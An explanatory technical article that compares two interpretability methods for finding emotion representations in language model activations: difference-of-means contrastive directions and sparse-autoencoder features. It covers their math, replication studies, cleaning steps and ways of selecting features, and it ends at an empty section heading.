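# Comparing contrastive emotion directions with sparse-autoencoder emotion features in language models

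## Two ways to find emotion in a model's activations

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. For each token it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, which researchers search for the concepts a text involves, such as a city, a bug in a program, or a feeling. To find emotions, they mostly use one of two methods. The contrastive method uses labeled texts. To find a single direction for grief, researchers average the activations over texts that express grief and subtract the average over texts that do not. In the sparse autoencoder method, a small second network learns, without labels, to break the activations into many reusable parts, and researchers then look for parts related to emotion.

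It is hard to tell whether the two methods find the same thing. Few studies have run both on emotions, so much of the evidence comes from other concepts, and "the same thing" has at least five meanings.

"Emotion" here means a model's representation of an emotion concept, where that representation affects what the model writes. It does not mean felt experience. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026), a study of Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5, leaves open whether the model feels anything.

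### The residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass each token through a stack of layers. The model keeps one vector per token, called the residual stream, and every layer updates it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this vector as the sum of the token's embedding (the learned vector the token starts from) and the outputs of all earlier layers. Each layer reads from the vector with a linear map and adds its output to it. That output stays in the vector unless a later layer removes it.

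An activation $h$ is the value of the residual stream at one token and one layer. It is a vector of $n$ numbers, where $n$ may be a few hundred in small models and can reach the tens of thousands in large ones. The individual numbers mean little. As Elhage and colleagues point out, rotating the whole residual stream, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, would not change the model's behavior. So there is no reason to expect any single coordinate to represent grief. If grief has a simple representation, it is a direction that mixes many coordinates.

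### Concepts as directions

Both methods assume the linear representation hypothesis, that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trace its appeal to older work on word vectors, where the vector from "king" to "queen" was nearly equal to the vector from "man" to "woman". The architecture is another reason to expect this. If layers read with linear maps and write by adding, a direction is about the simplest way to pass information from one layer to another, though Lee and colleagues call explanations of this kind largely speculative.

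Suppose grief does have a direction $v$. Then a researcher can take a reading by projecting an activation on it:

$$r = \frac{h \cdot v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

Here $h \cdot v$ is the dot product (multiply the two vectors number by number and add the results) and $\lVert v \rVert$ is the length of $v$. A large positive $r$ means the activation points strongly towards grief. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) describes the standard assumption that the size of this projection reflects the strength of the concept.

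The same vector also works as a lever. Steering replaces $h$ with $h + \alpha v$ while the model runs, where the number $\alpha$ sets how hard to push; a negative $\alpha$ pushes away from grief. Ablation takes the concept out, by subtracting from $h$ whatever part of it lies along $v$:

$$h' = h - \frac{h \cdot v}{\lVert v \rVert^2}\, v$$

If the output changes, the model was using something along that direction. None of this requires perfect linearity. *From Weights to Activations* (2026), a paper on steering as a way of adapting models, assumes only that approximately linear structure is stable and common enough for interventions to work.

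*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) separates three things "linear" can mean: that a simple classifier can read the concept off an activation, that pushing along a direction changes the output, and that an activation is a sum of such directions. The contrastive method relies on the first two, and the sparse autoencoder on the third. A concept could satisfy any one of these without the others, and some concepts don't fit a single direction. Lee and colleagues' counterexamples include the days of the week, which some models arrange in a circle. Sentiment and pessimism are the closest to emotion among their linear cases. This is encouraging, but they also argue that any such claim holds only for a particular model, layer, concept and dataset, so a linear result for sentiment doesn't establish one for grief.

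### The contrastive emotion direction

For an emotion $e$, the contrastive emotion direction is a difference of two means:

$$v_e = \frac{1}{N_e}\sum_{x \in T_e} h(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{N_c}\sum_{x \in T_c} h(x)$$

$T_e$ is a set of $N_e$ texts that express the emotion, $T_c$ is a set of $N_c$ comparison texts, and $h(x)$ is the activation for text $x$ at one chosen layer, often averaged over the text's tokens.

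Subtraction cancels whatever the two sets of texts have in common, such as English grammar or a storytelling style, but keeps their differences, including those unrelated to emotion. If the grief texts take place in hospitals and the comparison texts do not, $v_e$ will point partly towards hospitals. The choice of comparison also changes what the direction means. *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (2026) subtracts the average of seven other emotions, so each of its directions captures how one emotion differs from the others, and much less of how emotion differs from no emotion.

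### The sparse autoencoder

A model plausibly handles far more concepts than its residual stream has dimensions. According to the superposition hypothesis, it does this by giving concepts directions that are almost at right angles to each other. These directions seldom interfere because only a few concepts matter at any one token. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) start from this hypothesis and train sparse autoencoders to try to recover the directions.

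Their network has two layers. The encoder turns an activation $h$ into $F$ numbers, with $F$ much larger than $n$:

$$f_i(h) = \mathrm{ReLU}(u_i \cdot h + a_i), \qquad i = 1, \dots, F$$

Each $i$ is one dictionary feature. Its encoder direction $u_i$ is the vector against which the network compares the activation, $a_i$ is a learned constant, and ReLU is the activation function, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The result $f_i(h)$ is the feature's activation: how strongly it is on. The decoder then tries to rebuild $h$ from these numbers:

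$$\hat h = b + \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(h)\, d_i$$

where $\hat h$ is the rebuilt activation, $b$ is a learned constant vector and $d_i$ is the feature's decoder direction, the vector it adds when it is on. Training adjusts all of these to make the following loss small:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\, \lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(h)\, \lVert d_i \rVert \,\Big]$$

$\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the training activations. The term $\lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2$ penalises poor reconstruction, the sum penalises high total feature activation, and $\lambda$ sets their relative weight. The factor $\lVert d_i \rVert$ prevents training from reducing the penalty by shrinking every $f_i$ and lengthening every $d_i$ to match. The loss has no term for emotion or any other concept.

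Later sparse autoencoders vary in design and size. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, use Gemma Scope, a public collection of sparse autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models. Each feature in Gemma Scope must pass its own learned threshold to count as active, and training penalizes the number of active features instead of their total strength. *AI shares emotion with humans across languages and cultures* (2025) builds its emotion features from dictionaries of 16,384 and 131,072 entries. Templeton and colleagues trained three dictionaries on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, the largest with about 34 million entries. In all three of their dictionaries, fewer than 300 features were active at an average token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. The remaining variance, up to 35%, could include part of an emotion's representation.

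A dictionary feature thus has two vectors. Jørgensen and Hansen treat the encoder vector $u_i$ as a detector and the decoder vector $d_i$ as a generator. A good detector must respond to its own signal and ignore overlapping ones, so $u_i$ need not resemble the concept. They consider $d_i$ the better representation of what the feature stands for.

To steer with a feature, Templeton and colleagues set its activation to a chosen value $c$ and leave the reconstruction error as it was. A line of algebra reduces this to

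$$h' = h + \big(c - f_i(h)\big)\, d_i$$

which is ordinary steering along $d_i$, except that the size of the push depends on how strongly the feature was already on. Setting $c = 0$ ablates it.

Ablation can distinguish features the model uses from those that are merely active. Templeton and colleagues tried this on one prompt, an unfinished text in which John says he wants to be alone right now, ending "John feels". They compared the continuations "sad" and "happy", and found that removing the features for needing to be alone and for sadness had the largest effects. Ranking features by how strongly they were active gave a less useful list, with a feature for the word "be" in phrases like "want to be" near the top. *Why Are Some Emotions Harder for LLMs?* (2026) uses the same idea to select features whose ablation changes the model's answer about a particular emotion.

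### One sentence, two outputs

The sentence "Every morning she sets out two cups, then puts one back in the cupboard" contains no emotion word. Both the sentence and the numbers that follow are invented.

A bank of contrastive directions gives one signed number at the last token for each emotion on a list chosen in advance, such as grief 4.1, loneliness 2.8, calm 0.3 and joy −3.5. This output is short and easy to read, but it omits anything not on the list and doesn't show what in the sentence produced the grief score.

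The sparse autoencoder returns a list of perhaps a hundred active features out of many thousands. Most concern crockery, morning routines or third-person narration, but the list also includes features for the absence of a person (5.2), widowhood (3.9) and doing things alone (2.1). None of these may be labeled "grief", so a reader has to decide which ones count. Real sparse autoencoders behave somewhat like this. *The Echo Amplifies the Knowledge* (2026) reports that a grief passage activates features for loss, absence, loneliness, memory, love and physical heaviness, among others, but no single feature for grief. When one concept is spread over several narrower features, researchers call it feature splitting.

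### Five senses of agreement

The most literal test of whether the two methods agree is the cosine similarity between the contrastive direction $v_e$ and a decoder direction $d_i$, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they point in opposite directions. In spaces this large, two random directions are nearly always close to a right angle, so even a modest cosine can be far above chance while leaving most of the vector unmatched. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) points out that rotating or uniformly rescaling the space preserves the cosine, but stretching some dimensions more than others can change it, so the result depends on the choice of geometry as well as on the model. The paper's analysis also implies that contrastive and decoder directions are the same kind of object, since both are displacements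 of an activation. An encoder direction is used to read a value from an activation, so comparing it with a displacement requires an extra assumption.

A weaker test is whether the methods find the same subspace, meaning the set of all vectors that can be made by combining a few given directions. Suppose the grief direction is an equal mix of five decoder directions at right angles. Its cosine with each is only $1/\sqrt{5} \approx 0.45$, but it lies entirely inside the subspace that the five span. The test becomes uninformative with too many directions, because a few thousand decoder directions can span the entire residual stream of a mid-sized model, and then even a random vector passes.

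One can also compare the methods without comparing their vectors directly, by checking whether the same emotions come out similar under both. This means computing the similarity of each pair of emotions, such as grief and sadness or grief and joy, with each method and comparing the two grids. Raw values may differ because feature activations are never negative, so two emotions' activation patterns cannot have a negative cosine unless someone first subtracts an average, while contrastive directions can easily point in opposite ways. The ordering of the pairs can still match, but a match is weak evidence that the methods found the same representations. Sofroniew and colleagues, who found sadness next to grief and opposite joy, expected that a simple embedding of the emotion words might show much the same layout. Two methods could share that layout while using entirely separate parts of the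 residual stream.

The two methods agree in prediction when they identify the same new texts as grieving. They can agree even if their directions have little in common, because signals that differ inside the model may occur together in text, as widowhood and absence usually do. They can also disagree when their directions nearly coincide, because a projection varies continuously, whereas a dictionary feature stays at zero unless its encoder activates it.

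The two directions can also be compared by steering the model along each at matched strength and checking whether its writing changes in the same way. Matching strengths requires accounting for vector length, because the same $\alpha$ moves the activation further when the vector is longer. A concept can be readable from an activation without the model using it, a distinction Lee and colleagues think the literature often blurs. *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (2026) reports cases where probing and steering give different results, and argues that what a direction predicts and what it does depend on how the researcher's labels correspond to the structure of the model's own possible answers. Two directions that sort texts equally well may therefore steer quite differently.

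### Why agreement would be evidence

Each method can produce an emotion that isn't there, and they do it for different reasons.

A method based on labelled texts always produces a direction, because even two random piles of text will have some difference of means. Sofroniew and colleagues had a similar problem with a classifier they trained to detect emotions that characters feel but may not express. It scored well above chance on held-out dialogues, but the natural documents that activated it most had little discernible emotional content, and they suspect that it had learned quirks of its training data. Labels can also draw the wrong distinctions. Lee and colleagues recount that, in a model that plays the board game Othello, linear classifiers identified pieces as black or white with 62–75% accuracy, but as "mine" or "yours" with 99%. Human emotion words might likewise fail to match the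 distinctions a model uses, and we can't tell from the labels alone whether they do.

A sparse autoencoder is trained without labels, so training cannot build a labeller's idea of grief into its features. However, the features can be hard to interpret afterwards. Training optimises for good reconstruction from few active features, which Templeton and colleagues call only a proxy for interpretability. A person searching millions of features for grief will also probably find one whose top examples look sad, even if it does not represent grief.

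If a direction computed from labelled texts and a feature learned from unlabelled text match well beyond chance, the match is probably not an artifact of the labels or the sparsity penalty, since each was used in only one of the methods. It more likely reflects structure in the model's activations. The two results are not independent evidence, however, because both methods use the same activations. If grief and hospitals appear together throughout the text, both methods may pick up a mixture of the two. The evidence is weaker still when a researcher uses the same labelled texts to compute the direction and to choose the features, because some of the agreement then comes from the selection.

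## Building the contrastive emotion direction

To compute a contrastive emotion direction, a researcher has to choose the texts, the comparison set, the tokens to average over, the layer, and whether to clean up the result. These choices affect the direction more than the simple formula suggests. In *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models*, Jeong (2026) extracted emotion directions from Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B under settings that differed in eight respects, including token position, layer and centering, and tabulated the similarity of every pair of emotions for each version. Within a single model, the tables correlated at only 0.02 to 0.03. When Jeong used the same procedure on five series of small models, the tables from different series correlated at 0.74 to 0.92. Changing the procedure therefore changed the tables far more than changing the model did, although it is unclear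 from these results which of the eight settings was responsible.

### Texts

Several studies use GoEmotions, a collection of Reddit comments that people labeled with 27 emotions or as neutral. The comments are real writing, but nobody controlled their topics, so a direction for anger may partly represent the topics that annoy people on Reddit. Researchers can avoid this problem by having a language model write texts on the same topics for every emotion. The direction then captures emotion as that model portrays it, which may be more stereotyped than emotion in ordinary writing.

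The researcher must also decide whether to have the model read emotional text or write it. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (Jeong, 2026) compares the two in nine models and finds that writing separates the emotions more clearly. Reading and writing can also give different directions. Their similarity tables correlated at 0.36 in Llama 3.1 8B and at 0.09 in Mistral 7B.

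### Comparison set

A researcher can build the direction from matched prompts that differ only in the emotion. For example, they might put the same twenty questions to a model twice, once telling it to answer as someone in grief and once as someone who is not. Topic and format are the same, so they cancel. The direction keeps everything the two instructions changed, including grief, being emotional at all, and perhaps playing a role. If the second instruction is to answer as someone joyful, the direction is grief minus joy, and a high reading may mean a lot of grief or very little joy.

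Subtracting neutral text is simpler because the same neutral set works for every emotion. In *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) subtract the mean activation on neutral GoEmotions comments from the mean on comments with one emotion. The resulting direction reflects the specific emotion, whatever emotional comments have in common, and any difference in subject matter between them and neutral comments.

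A researcher can also subtract the average over all the emotions on the list, which cancels whatever they share. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an activation has just three coordinates:

| Mean activation on | Emotional in general | Pleasantness | Intensity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral texts | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Grief texts | 7 | −3 | −1 |
| Joy texts | 7 | 4 | 0 |
| Anger texts | 7 | −1 | 1 |

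With neutral text as the baseline, the grief direction is (6, −3, −1) and the joy direction is (6, 4, 0). Their cosine similarity is 0.49, even though the emotions are opposites, because both directions mostly represent emotional content in general. Using the average of the three emotions, (7, 0, 0), as the baseline instead gives (0, −3, −1) for grief and (0, 4, 0) for joy, and the cosine similarity drops to −0.95.

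The drawback is that we can no longer use the grief direction to distinguish emotional texts from neutral ones. A neutral text and an even blend of the three emotions both score zero on it.

The directions also depend on the word list, since adding an emotion changes the average and therefore every direction. They always sum to zero, so eight directions span at most seven dimensions. *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* leaves the emotion itself out of the average, which lengthens each of the study's eight directions by a factor of 8/7 without changing where they point.

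Subtracting the mean of all the emotion-minus-neutral directions from each one cancels the neutral text exactly, so each resulting direction compares one emotion with the average across emotions. Sun and colleagues do this before analyzing the geometry of their directions.

### The recipe used on Claude Sonnet 4.5

Sofroniew and colleagues had Claude write 12 one-paragraph stories for every combination of 171 emotion words and 100 topics, such as a neighbor who wants to install a fence or a student accused of plagiarism. This produced 205,200 stories, or 1,200 per emotion. They told Claude to convey the feeling through actions, bodily sensations, dialogue, thoughts and setting, without using the emotion word or its direct synonyms. Because each topic occurs equally often under each emotion, subtracting the average over emotions also cancels the effect of the topics, so the design has much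 of the benefit of matched prompts.

They then ran the stories through the model and averaged the residual stream over each story's tokens from the 50th onward, by which point the emotion should be apparent. Averaging again over an emotion's 1,200 stories gives a mean $\bar h_e$, from which they subtracted the mean over all emotions:

$$u_e = \bar h_e - \frac{1}{171}\sum_{k=1}^{171} \bar h_k$$

The last step is a clean-up. Sofroniew and colleagues had noticed that things unrelated to emotion could move the readings. To find out what neutral text does to activations, they used dialogues in which a person asks for help with code, facts or practical tasks and an AI answers without any pleasantries. They applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most, and kept the top components $p_1, \dots, p_m$, as many as it took to explain 50% of the variance.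 Then they removed those components from each emotion direction:

$$v_e = u_e - \sum_{j=1}^{m} (u_e \cdot p_j)\, p_j$$

Neutral dialogues vary a great deal along some directions, perhaps between code and prose. If an emotion direction lies even slightly along one of these, its readings will vary for reasons unrelated to emotion. Projecting these directions out of the emotion direction removes this noise, which subtracting a mean would leave in place, but it also removes any emotional information along them. Sofroniew and colleagues report steadier readings from token to token after the projection, but their qualitative findings also held for the raw directions.

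For most analyses, they used a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model. Their experiments suggest that activations near this layer represent the emotion relevant to what the model is about to write, whereas early layers mostly reflect the emotional tone of individual words.

### What the replications changed

Sofroniew and colleagues released neither their code nor their stories, so anyone repeating the work had to fill in the missing details. *Reproduction Report (Part 1)* (Hong, 2026) used Llama 3.1 8B. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (Hollowell, 2026) used the base version of Gemma 2 27B, which has not been trained as an assistant. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (van der Ben, Baur and colleagues, 2026) describes a much smaller version of the work, run on two models.

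| Model | Stories per emotion | Neutral texts | Layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (original) | 1,200 | dialogues, number unpublished | about two-thirds through |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 1,200 | 200 factual dialogues | 21 of 32 |
| Gemma 2 27B, base | 1,200 | 500 dialogues | 31 of 46 |
| Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B | 9 | 40 stories | nearly every layer |

Hollowell copied the method most closely, using the same words, topics and prompts, and again having Claude Sonnet 4.5 write the stories. The main axis along which the 171 directions differ correlated with human ratings of pleasantness at 0.72 (0.81 in Claude), and the second axis with ratings of arousal at 0.67 (0.66 in Claude). The arousal result depended on the long word list, since the median correlation fell to 0.43 when Hollowell kept random sets of 27 emotions. This probably explains why Sun and colleagues, who had 27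 emotions, found no single axis that correlated with arousal above 0.54.

Hong's word list is the same length as the one Sofroniew and colleagues published, but some words differ. For example, "soothed", "repulsed" and "revolted" appear in Hong's results but not in the published list. Hong first tried 30 emotions with 50 stories each. In the full run, the intended emotion scored highest in 9 of 12 short test scenarios, up from 6 in the first run, even though the directions from the two runs had a cosine similarity of about 0.95. A small change in direction can evidently matter, though Hong changed the word list and the number of stories together.

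Van der Ben and colleagues varied which model wrote the stories. In both of the models they tested, the correlation with arousal was at most 0.21 for stories written by Apertus and above 0.40 for those written by Gemma. The best layer also differed between the two models. In Gemma-4-E4B, pleasantness was clearest about a third of the way through the model, and on one set of stories it had almost vanished by layer 18 of 42. In Apertus-8B, it appeared only in the second half. The two-thirds depth used for Claude would therefore suit Apertus-8B but not Gemma-4-E4B. Instead of using a fixed depth, Jeong chooses the layer where the emotions are least similar on average. This layer fell between 25% and 58% of the way through the twelve models tested. Jeong also reads only the last token of each passage.

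Van der Ben and colleagues describe removing neutral components but do not mention subtracting the mean over emotions. Omitting that step does not harm their own analysis, because principal component analysis subtracts a mean anyway. It would matter for a comparison with a sparse-autoencoder dictionary, because all 171 of their directions probably share a large component that is not specific to any emotion.

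*Reading Between The Lines* (2026) uses another variant, with 23 emotions and 250 neutral stories. On held-out stories, the correct emotion ranked 3.9 out of 23 on average, compared with 12 by chance. This shows that the cleaned directions distinguish the emotions used to build them, but not whether the clean-up helped, because there is no comparison with the raw directions.

### Raw against cleaned directions

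*Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* compares emotion directions before and after cleaning, using GoEmotions comments and two Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 3 billion parameters. It measures how well a direction picks out its own emotion by AUROC, the chance that a comment with the emotion scores above a comment without it (0.5 is guessing). Cleaning raised the average AUROC across emotions and layers from 0.616 to 0.883 in the smaller model and from 0.611 to 0.891 in the larger. The study also builds a valence direction, pleasant emotions minus unpleasant ones, and compares it with a direction for positive sentiment in tweets. Cleaning raised their cosine similarity from 0.08 to 0.72 in the smaller model and from 0.17 to 0.66 in the larger.

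The likely reason is that a single component accounts for more than 99% of the variance of neutral text at the layers the study chose. The 50% rule therefore removed only that direction, which had apparently been obscuring the emotions. Yet classifiers trained to predict sentiment from the eight emotion scores did no better after the clean-up. On tweets, accuracy fell from 88.7% to 88.0% in the smaller model and from 90.7% to 90.1% in the larger. This is probably because a trained classifier can learn to cancel a disturbance common to all eight scores, while a single projection or cosine cannot.

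Cleaning had much less effect in Gemma 2 27B, where Hollowell's projection removed 18% of the variance of the raw directions and raised the correlation with pleasantness only from 0.68 to 0.72. Cleaning therefore matters more when one direction dominates a model's activations, which makes raw cosines hard to trust. Jeong found an extreme case in the base version of Gemma-3 1B, whose activations nearly all point the same way. Its table of emotion similarities correlated at about 0.20 with that of every other model.

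### How a direction goes wrong

If a grief direction also encodes a topic such as hospitals, unemotional text about hospitals, such as a notice of visiting hours, will get a high reading. Pairing every topic with every emotion prevents this for the topics on the list, but not for the situations a writer invents to suit the emotion. In Claude, the direction for "desperate" promotes the word "bankrupt" alongside "desperate" and "urgent". Money trouble may be part of the model's concept of desperation, or it may be left over from stories about unpaid rent. We can't tell which from the promoted words alone.

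Contrastive directions can also capture the style of the stories. In Hollowell's replication, sixteen directions for varieties of fear picked out largely the same passages of ordinary text, and Hollowell likens them to a single detector of racing hearts. This may be partly because the story prompt asks for bodily sensations. To measure how much comes from vocabulary alone, Hollowell repeated the procedure on the stories' token embeddings, without running any layer of the model. The resulting table of similarities between emotions had a cosine similarity of 0.88 with the table from layer 31. Arousal was the exception, since its correlation with human ratings was 0.18 in the embeddings and 0.67 at layer 31. A direction that does no better than this baseline may be picking up little more than word choice.

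The single highest-scoring token is a poor guide to what a direction represents. Across about 47,000 documents, 90 of Hollowell's 171 directions scored highest on a numeral, punctuation mark, function word or space, often the digit in an anonymized name. The surrounding passages were generally emotional, though a patent for a combustion engine ranked near the top for both "desperate" and "surprised".

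In conversations, a direction can also represent the wrong speaker's emotion. Sofroniew and colleagues had a model write dialogues in which each speaker's emotion varied independently, and found that the directions for the current speaker's emotion and the other speaker's emotion are nearly perpendicular. Averaging over the assistant's replies in chats with angry customers will therefore produce a direction for the other speaker's anger. The mistake shows up only when the direction is tested on conversations where the two speakers feel different emotions.

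A reading can be misleading even when it is taken at the right tokens. When a user writes that they feel great after taking 8,000 mg of Tylenol, a dangerous dose, Claude's "terrified" reading rises on the user's own words because it reflects the danger rather than the mood the user expresses.

### What to record for a fair comparison

A contrastive direction can only be compared with a sparse autoencoder's features if it is computed from activations at the same point in the model where the autoencoder was trained. It is easy to choose a layer that is off by one. Jeong notes that the output of block $N$ in TransformerLens, a popular research library, is entry $N+1$ in the list that Hugging Face's library returns, because entry 0 holds the embeddings. TransformerLens can also adjust a model's weights on loading, which changes the residual stream. Hollowell switched this off to match the released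 model's activations.

Both methods also have to use the same token positions. If the direction is computed from activations averaged from the 50th token onward, the feature activations should come from the same tokens of the same texts, with the same chat formatting.

A report should state which mean the researcher subtracted and which neutral components, if any, they removed. Decoder directions have not been cleaned this way, so a fair report gives the cosine for both the raw and the cleaned emotion direction, or applies the same projection to the emotion and decoder directions. Readings need centering too. On Hollowell's raw projections, the highest-scoring emotion was wrong in all 12 test scenarios because some directions gave high readings on everything. After Hollowell subtracted each direction's average reading, the intended emotion ranked in the top 15 of 171 every time. Hollowell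 treats this result only as a clue because the correction was chosen after the first test failed.

Scaling doesn't affect a cosine, but it does affect readings and steering. *Reading Between The Lines* sets every direction to length 1, which discards some information, because length correlated with pleasantness at 0.41 in Hollowell's directions. Some sparse autoencoders also rescale activations before training, so a reading of 5 on a direction can't be meaningfully compared with a feature activation of 5 unless the scale factor is known.

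A record of how a direction was built should include the numerical precision, because it can affect the results. Hollowell found cosines of at least 0.9998 between directions computed in 16-bit and 32-bit floating point. But when Jeong compared models in 16-bit floating point with the same models compressed to 8-bit integers, the tables of emotion similarities correlated at only 0.53 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.22 for Mistral 7B.

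## Selecting emotion features from a dictionary

Before comparing the two methods, a researcher has to decide which dictionary features concern emotion, because each feature is labeled only with an index number. A contrastive direction for grief doesn't need this step, since it is computed from texts collected because they are about grief. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual size of a dictionary as 16,384 to 262,144 features, with typically fewer than 1% of them active on a given input.

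Researchers have mostly selected emotion features by reading their automatically generated descriptions, looking for features that respond to emotional text but not to neutral text, starting from a list of emotion words, or ablating features and checking whether the model's answer changes. Depending on the procedure, they can end up with about three features for one emotion at a layer or with more than a thousand.

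### Reading automatic descriptions

Many public dictionaries include a short description of each feature, written by a language model. To produce one, a researcher collects the passages that most strongly activate the feature and prompts the model to describe what they have in common. The researcher then gives a model the description and some new passages, and prompts it to predict which of them activate the feature. The accuracy of these predictions is the description's detection score.

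*Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) uses 40 passages to write each feature's description and another 100, half of which activate the feature, to score it. Describing and scoring 540 features cost about $50. At that rate, a dictionary of 16,384 features would cost about $1,500 to describe and score. Researchers looking for grief features can then search the descriptions for "grief", "mourning" or "loss".

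This is the quickest of the four procedures, but the descriptions are unreliable. *Follow the Features* (2026) looked on Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features, for four important features from Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries, and only one had both a description and a record of the text that activates it. Some descriptions are wrong. *FADE* (2025) gives the example of features for things like line breaks. These were missing from the texts used to write the descriptions, so the describing model was given only unrelated sentences and described those. The same could happen to an emotion that seldom appears in the sample.

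Kim and colleagues list several other ways descriptions can fail. The most worrying for emotion features is missing the topic or tone the passages share. For example, a model might describe a feature for quiet domestic grief as "kitchen objects".

Many features can also have the same description. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, examined 722 features hand-labeled by experts and found that 82.1% shared their label with at least one other. The label "plural nouns" alone covered 101 features. Most of the common labels were grammatical, and the features came from two models and many layers, so we can't infer how many "sadness" features a single dictionary would have. But a search for "sadness" could well return a long list of features that the descriptions don't distinguish. A high detection score wouldn't help, because it shows only that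 a description fits a feature, and the same description may fit many others equally well. McCann also cites work in which sparse autoencoders trained on randomly initialized models scored similarly to those trained on real models. It seems wise to use the descriptions only as a cross-check, as *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) does.

These descriptions concern what activates a feature. Researchers can also find which words a feature promotes by multiplying its decoder direction by the matrix that converts activations into word scores. Presa and de Oliveira (2026), in *Compositional Literary Primitives in Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, used this method to search for features for 27 emotions in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. A language model rated how well each feature's top 25 words matched the emotion. They then steered with the best candidates, and five language models judged which emotion the resulting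 text expressed.

The ratings predicted the steering results poorly. One feature in Llama promoted the words "comedy" and "comedian" and was rated 10 out of 10, but steering with it produced embarrassment in two of three runs. Another feature, whose top words included "atmospheric", "feeling" and "impact", was rated 7 but produced awe in every run. Presa and de Oliveira also steered with random features as a control. One of these made the text incoherent, and the judges labeled it "confusion" in six of seven runs. Without the control, one could easily have mistaken that effect for evidence of a confusion feature.

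### Comparing emotional and neutral text

The second procedure is closer to the contrastive method because it uses two sets of texts. Jared Glover used a simple version in *The Echo Amplifies the Knowledge*, applying Gemma 3 1B and a dictionary of 16,384 features to eight emotional passages (hope, grief, rage, joy, fear, love, betrayal and awe) and eight neutral ones on subjects such as cooking and the weather. Glover selected features whose activation was above 5 on emotional text and below 1 on neutral text. At layer 22, which separated the two kinds of text best, 310 features met these thresholds, about 1.9% of the dictionary.

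It's unclear how many of these 310 features are about emotion. With only eight passages on each side, the two sets could differ in many other ways. If the emotional passages are about people and the neutral ones are about the weather, features for family members or for storytelling in general could also be selected.

The procedure also selects features that many emotions have in common. The activation patterns for the eight emotions had an average cosine similarity of 0.88, and even the least similar pair, love and betrayal, had a similarity of 0.82. When Glover steered with the full patterns, the output was the same whichever emotion they came from. Glover got distinct effects only by using the 50 features that differed most from the average over all the experiences in an experiment. Subtracting the average over emotions from a contrastive direction solves the same problem in a similar way.

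Matching the two sets of texts more closely reduces the effect of subject matter. In *How Emotion Shapes the Behavior of LLMs and Agents*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-8B pairs of prompts with the same task but different emotion labels. For each of valence, arousal and dominance (the sense of being in control), they took the 50 features whose activations differed most and kept those that behaved consistently across pairs. This design controls for the task, but some of the features may only detect emotion words in the prompt because the labels still differ.

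A similar approach has worked on speech. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Emotion Control in Text-to-Speech* (2026) compares each emotion with a matched neutral condition and keeps the six most selective features. For anger, all six were active in the angry condition and inactive in the neutral one.

A feature that responds strongly to an emotion may instead represent a situation in which the emotion is common. Presa and de Oliveira looked at the Llama features that responded most strongly to scenes of boredom, excitement and confusion. The boredom feature promoted words like "waiting", the excitement feature "festival" and "concert", and the confusion feature "street" and "sidewalk".

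### Starting from emotion words

The third procedure needs no emotional passages at all. Wu, Wang and colleagues developed it for *AI shares emotion with humans across languages and cultures*, using Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B, in English and Chinese. They started with 26 emotion words and built a set of features for each in four steps:

1. They took related words from a large survey in which people gave three associations for each word they saw. For "joy", they collected the words people gave in response to "joy" and the words that made people think of it. This produced an average of 290 English words per emotion.
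2. They ran each word through the model and the dictionary, recording the activation of every feature.
3. They kept up to ten words whose feature activations had the highest cosine similarity to those of the emotion word itself.
4. They took every feature that was active on at least one of these words.

They combined the sets for all 26 emotions into what they call an emotion space. They repeated this at three depths in each model, with two dictionary widths at each depth. For their main analyses, they chose the layer where replacing activations with the dictionary's reconstruction harmed the model's predictions least.

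At layer 9 of Gemma, the average English emotion had 1,277 features, and the whole space had 8,249, half of the 16,384 in the dictionary. The fourth step probably makes the sets this large. It doesn't compare against neutral words or require a minimum activation, so a feature for adjectives, or for English words in general, would count as an emotion feature. The sets were much smaller at layer 31, with an average of 246 features per emotion.

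Wu and colleagues needed a shorter list of features for steering, so they used non-negative matrix factorization, which approximates a table of activations as a sum of a few recurring patterns. They kept the most prominent features from the main patterns, which reduced the English set for fear from 986 features to 45.

The procedure depends heavily on the choice of words. The 26 emotions come from a psychological taxonomy that includes "entrancement", but Wu and colleagues' list has "entrapment" instead, with a Chinese label that means "trap". The features selected for this category presumably relate more to being trapped than to being captivated. Single words also lack context, so the procedure will miss a feature that responds to a scene implying grief, such as someone setting out two cups and then putting one away, but not to the word "grief".

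### Ablating features

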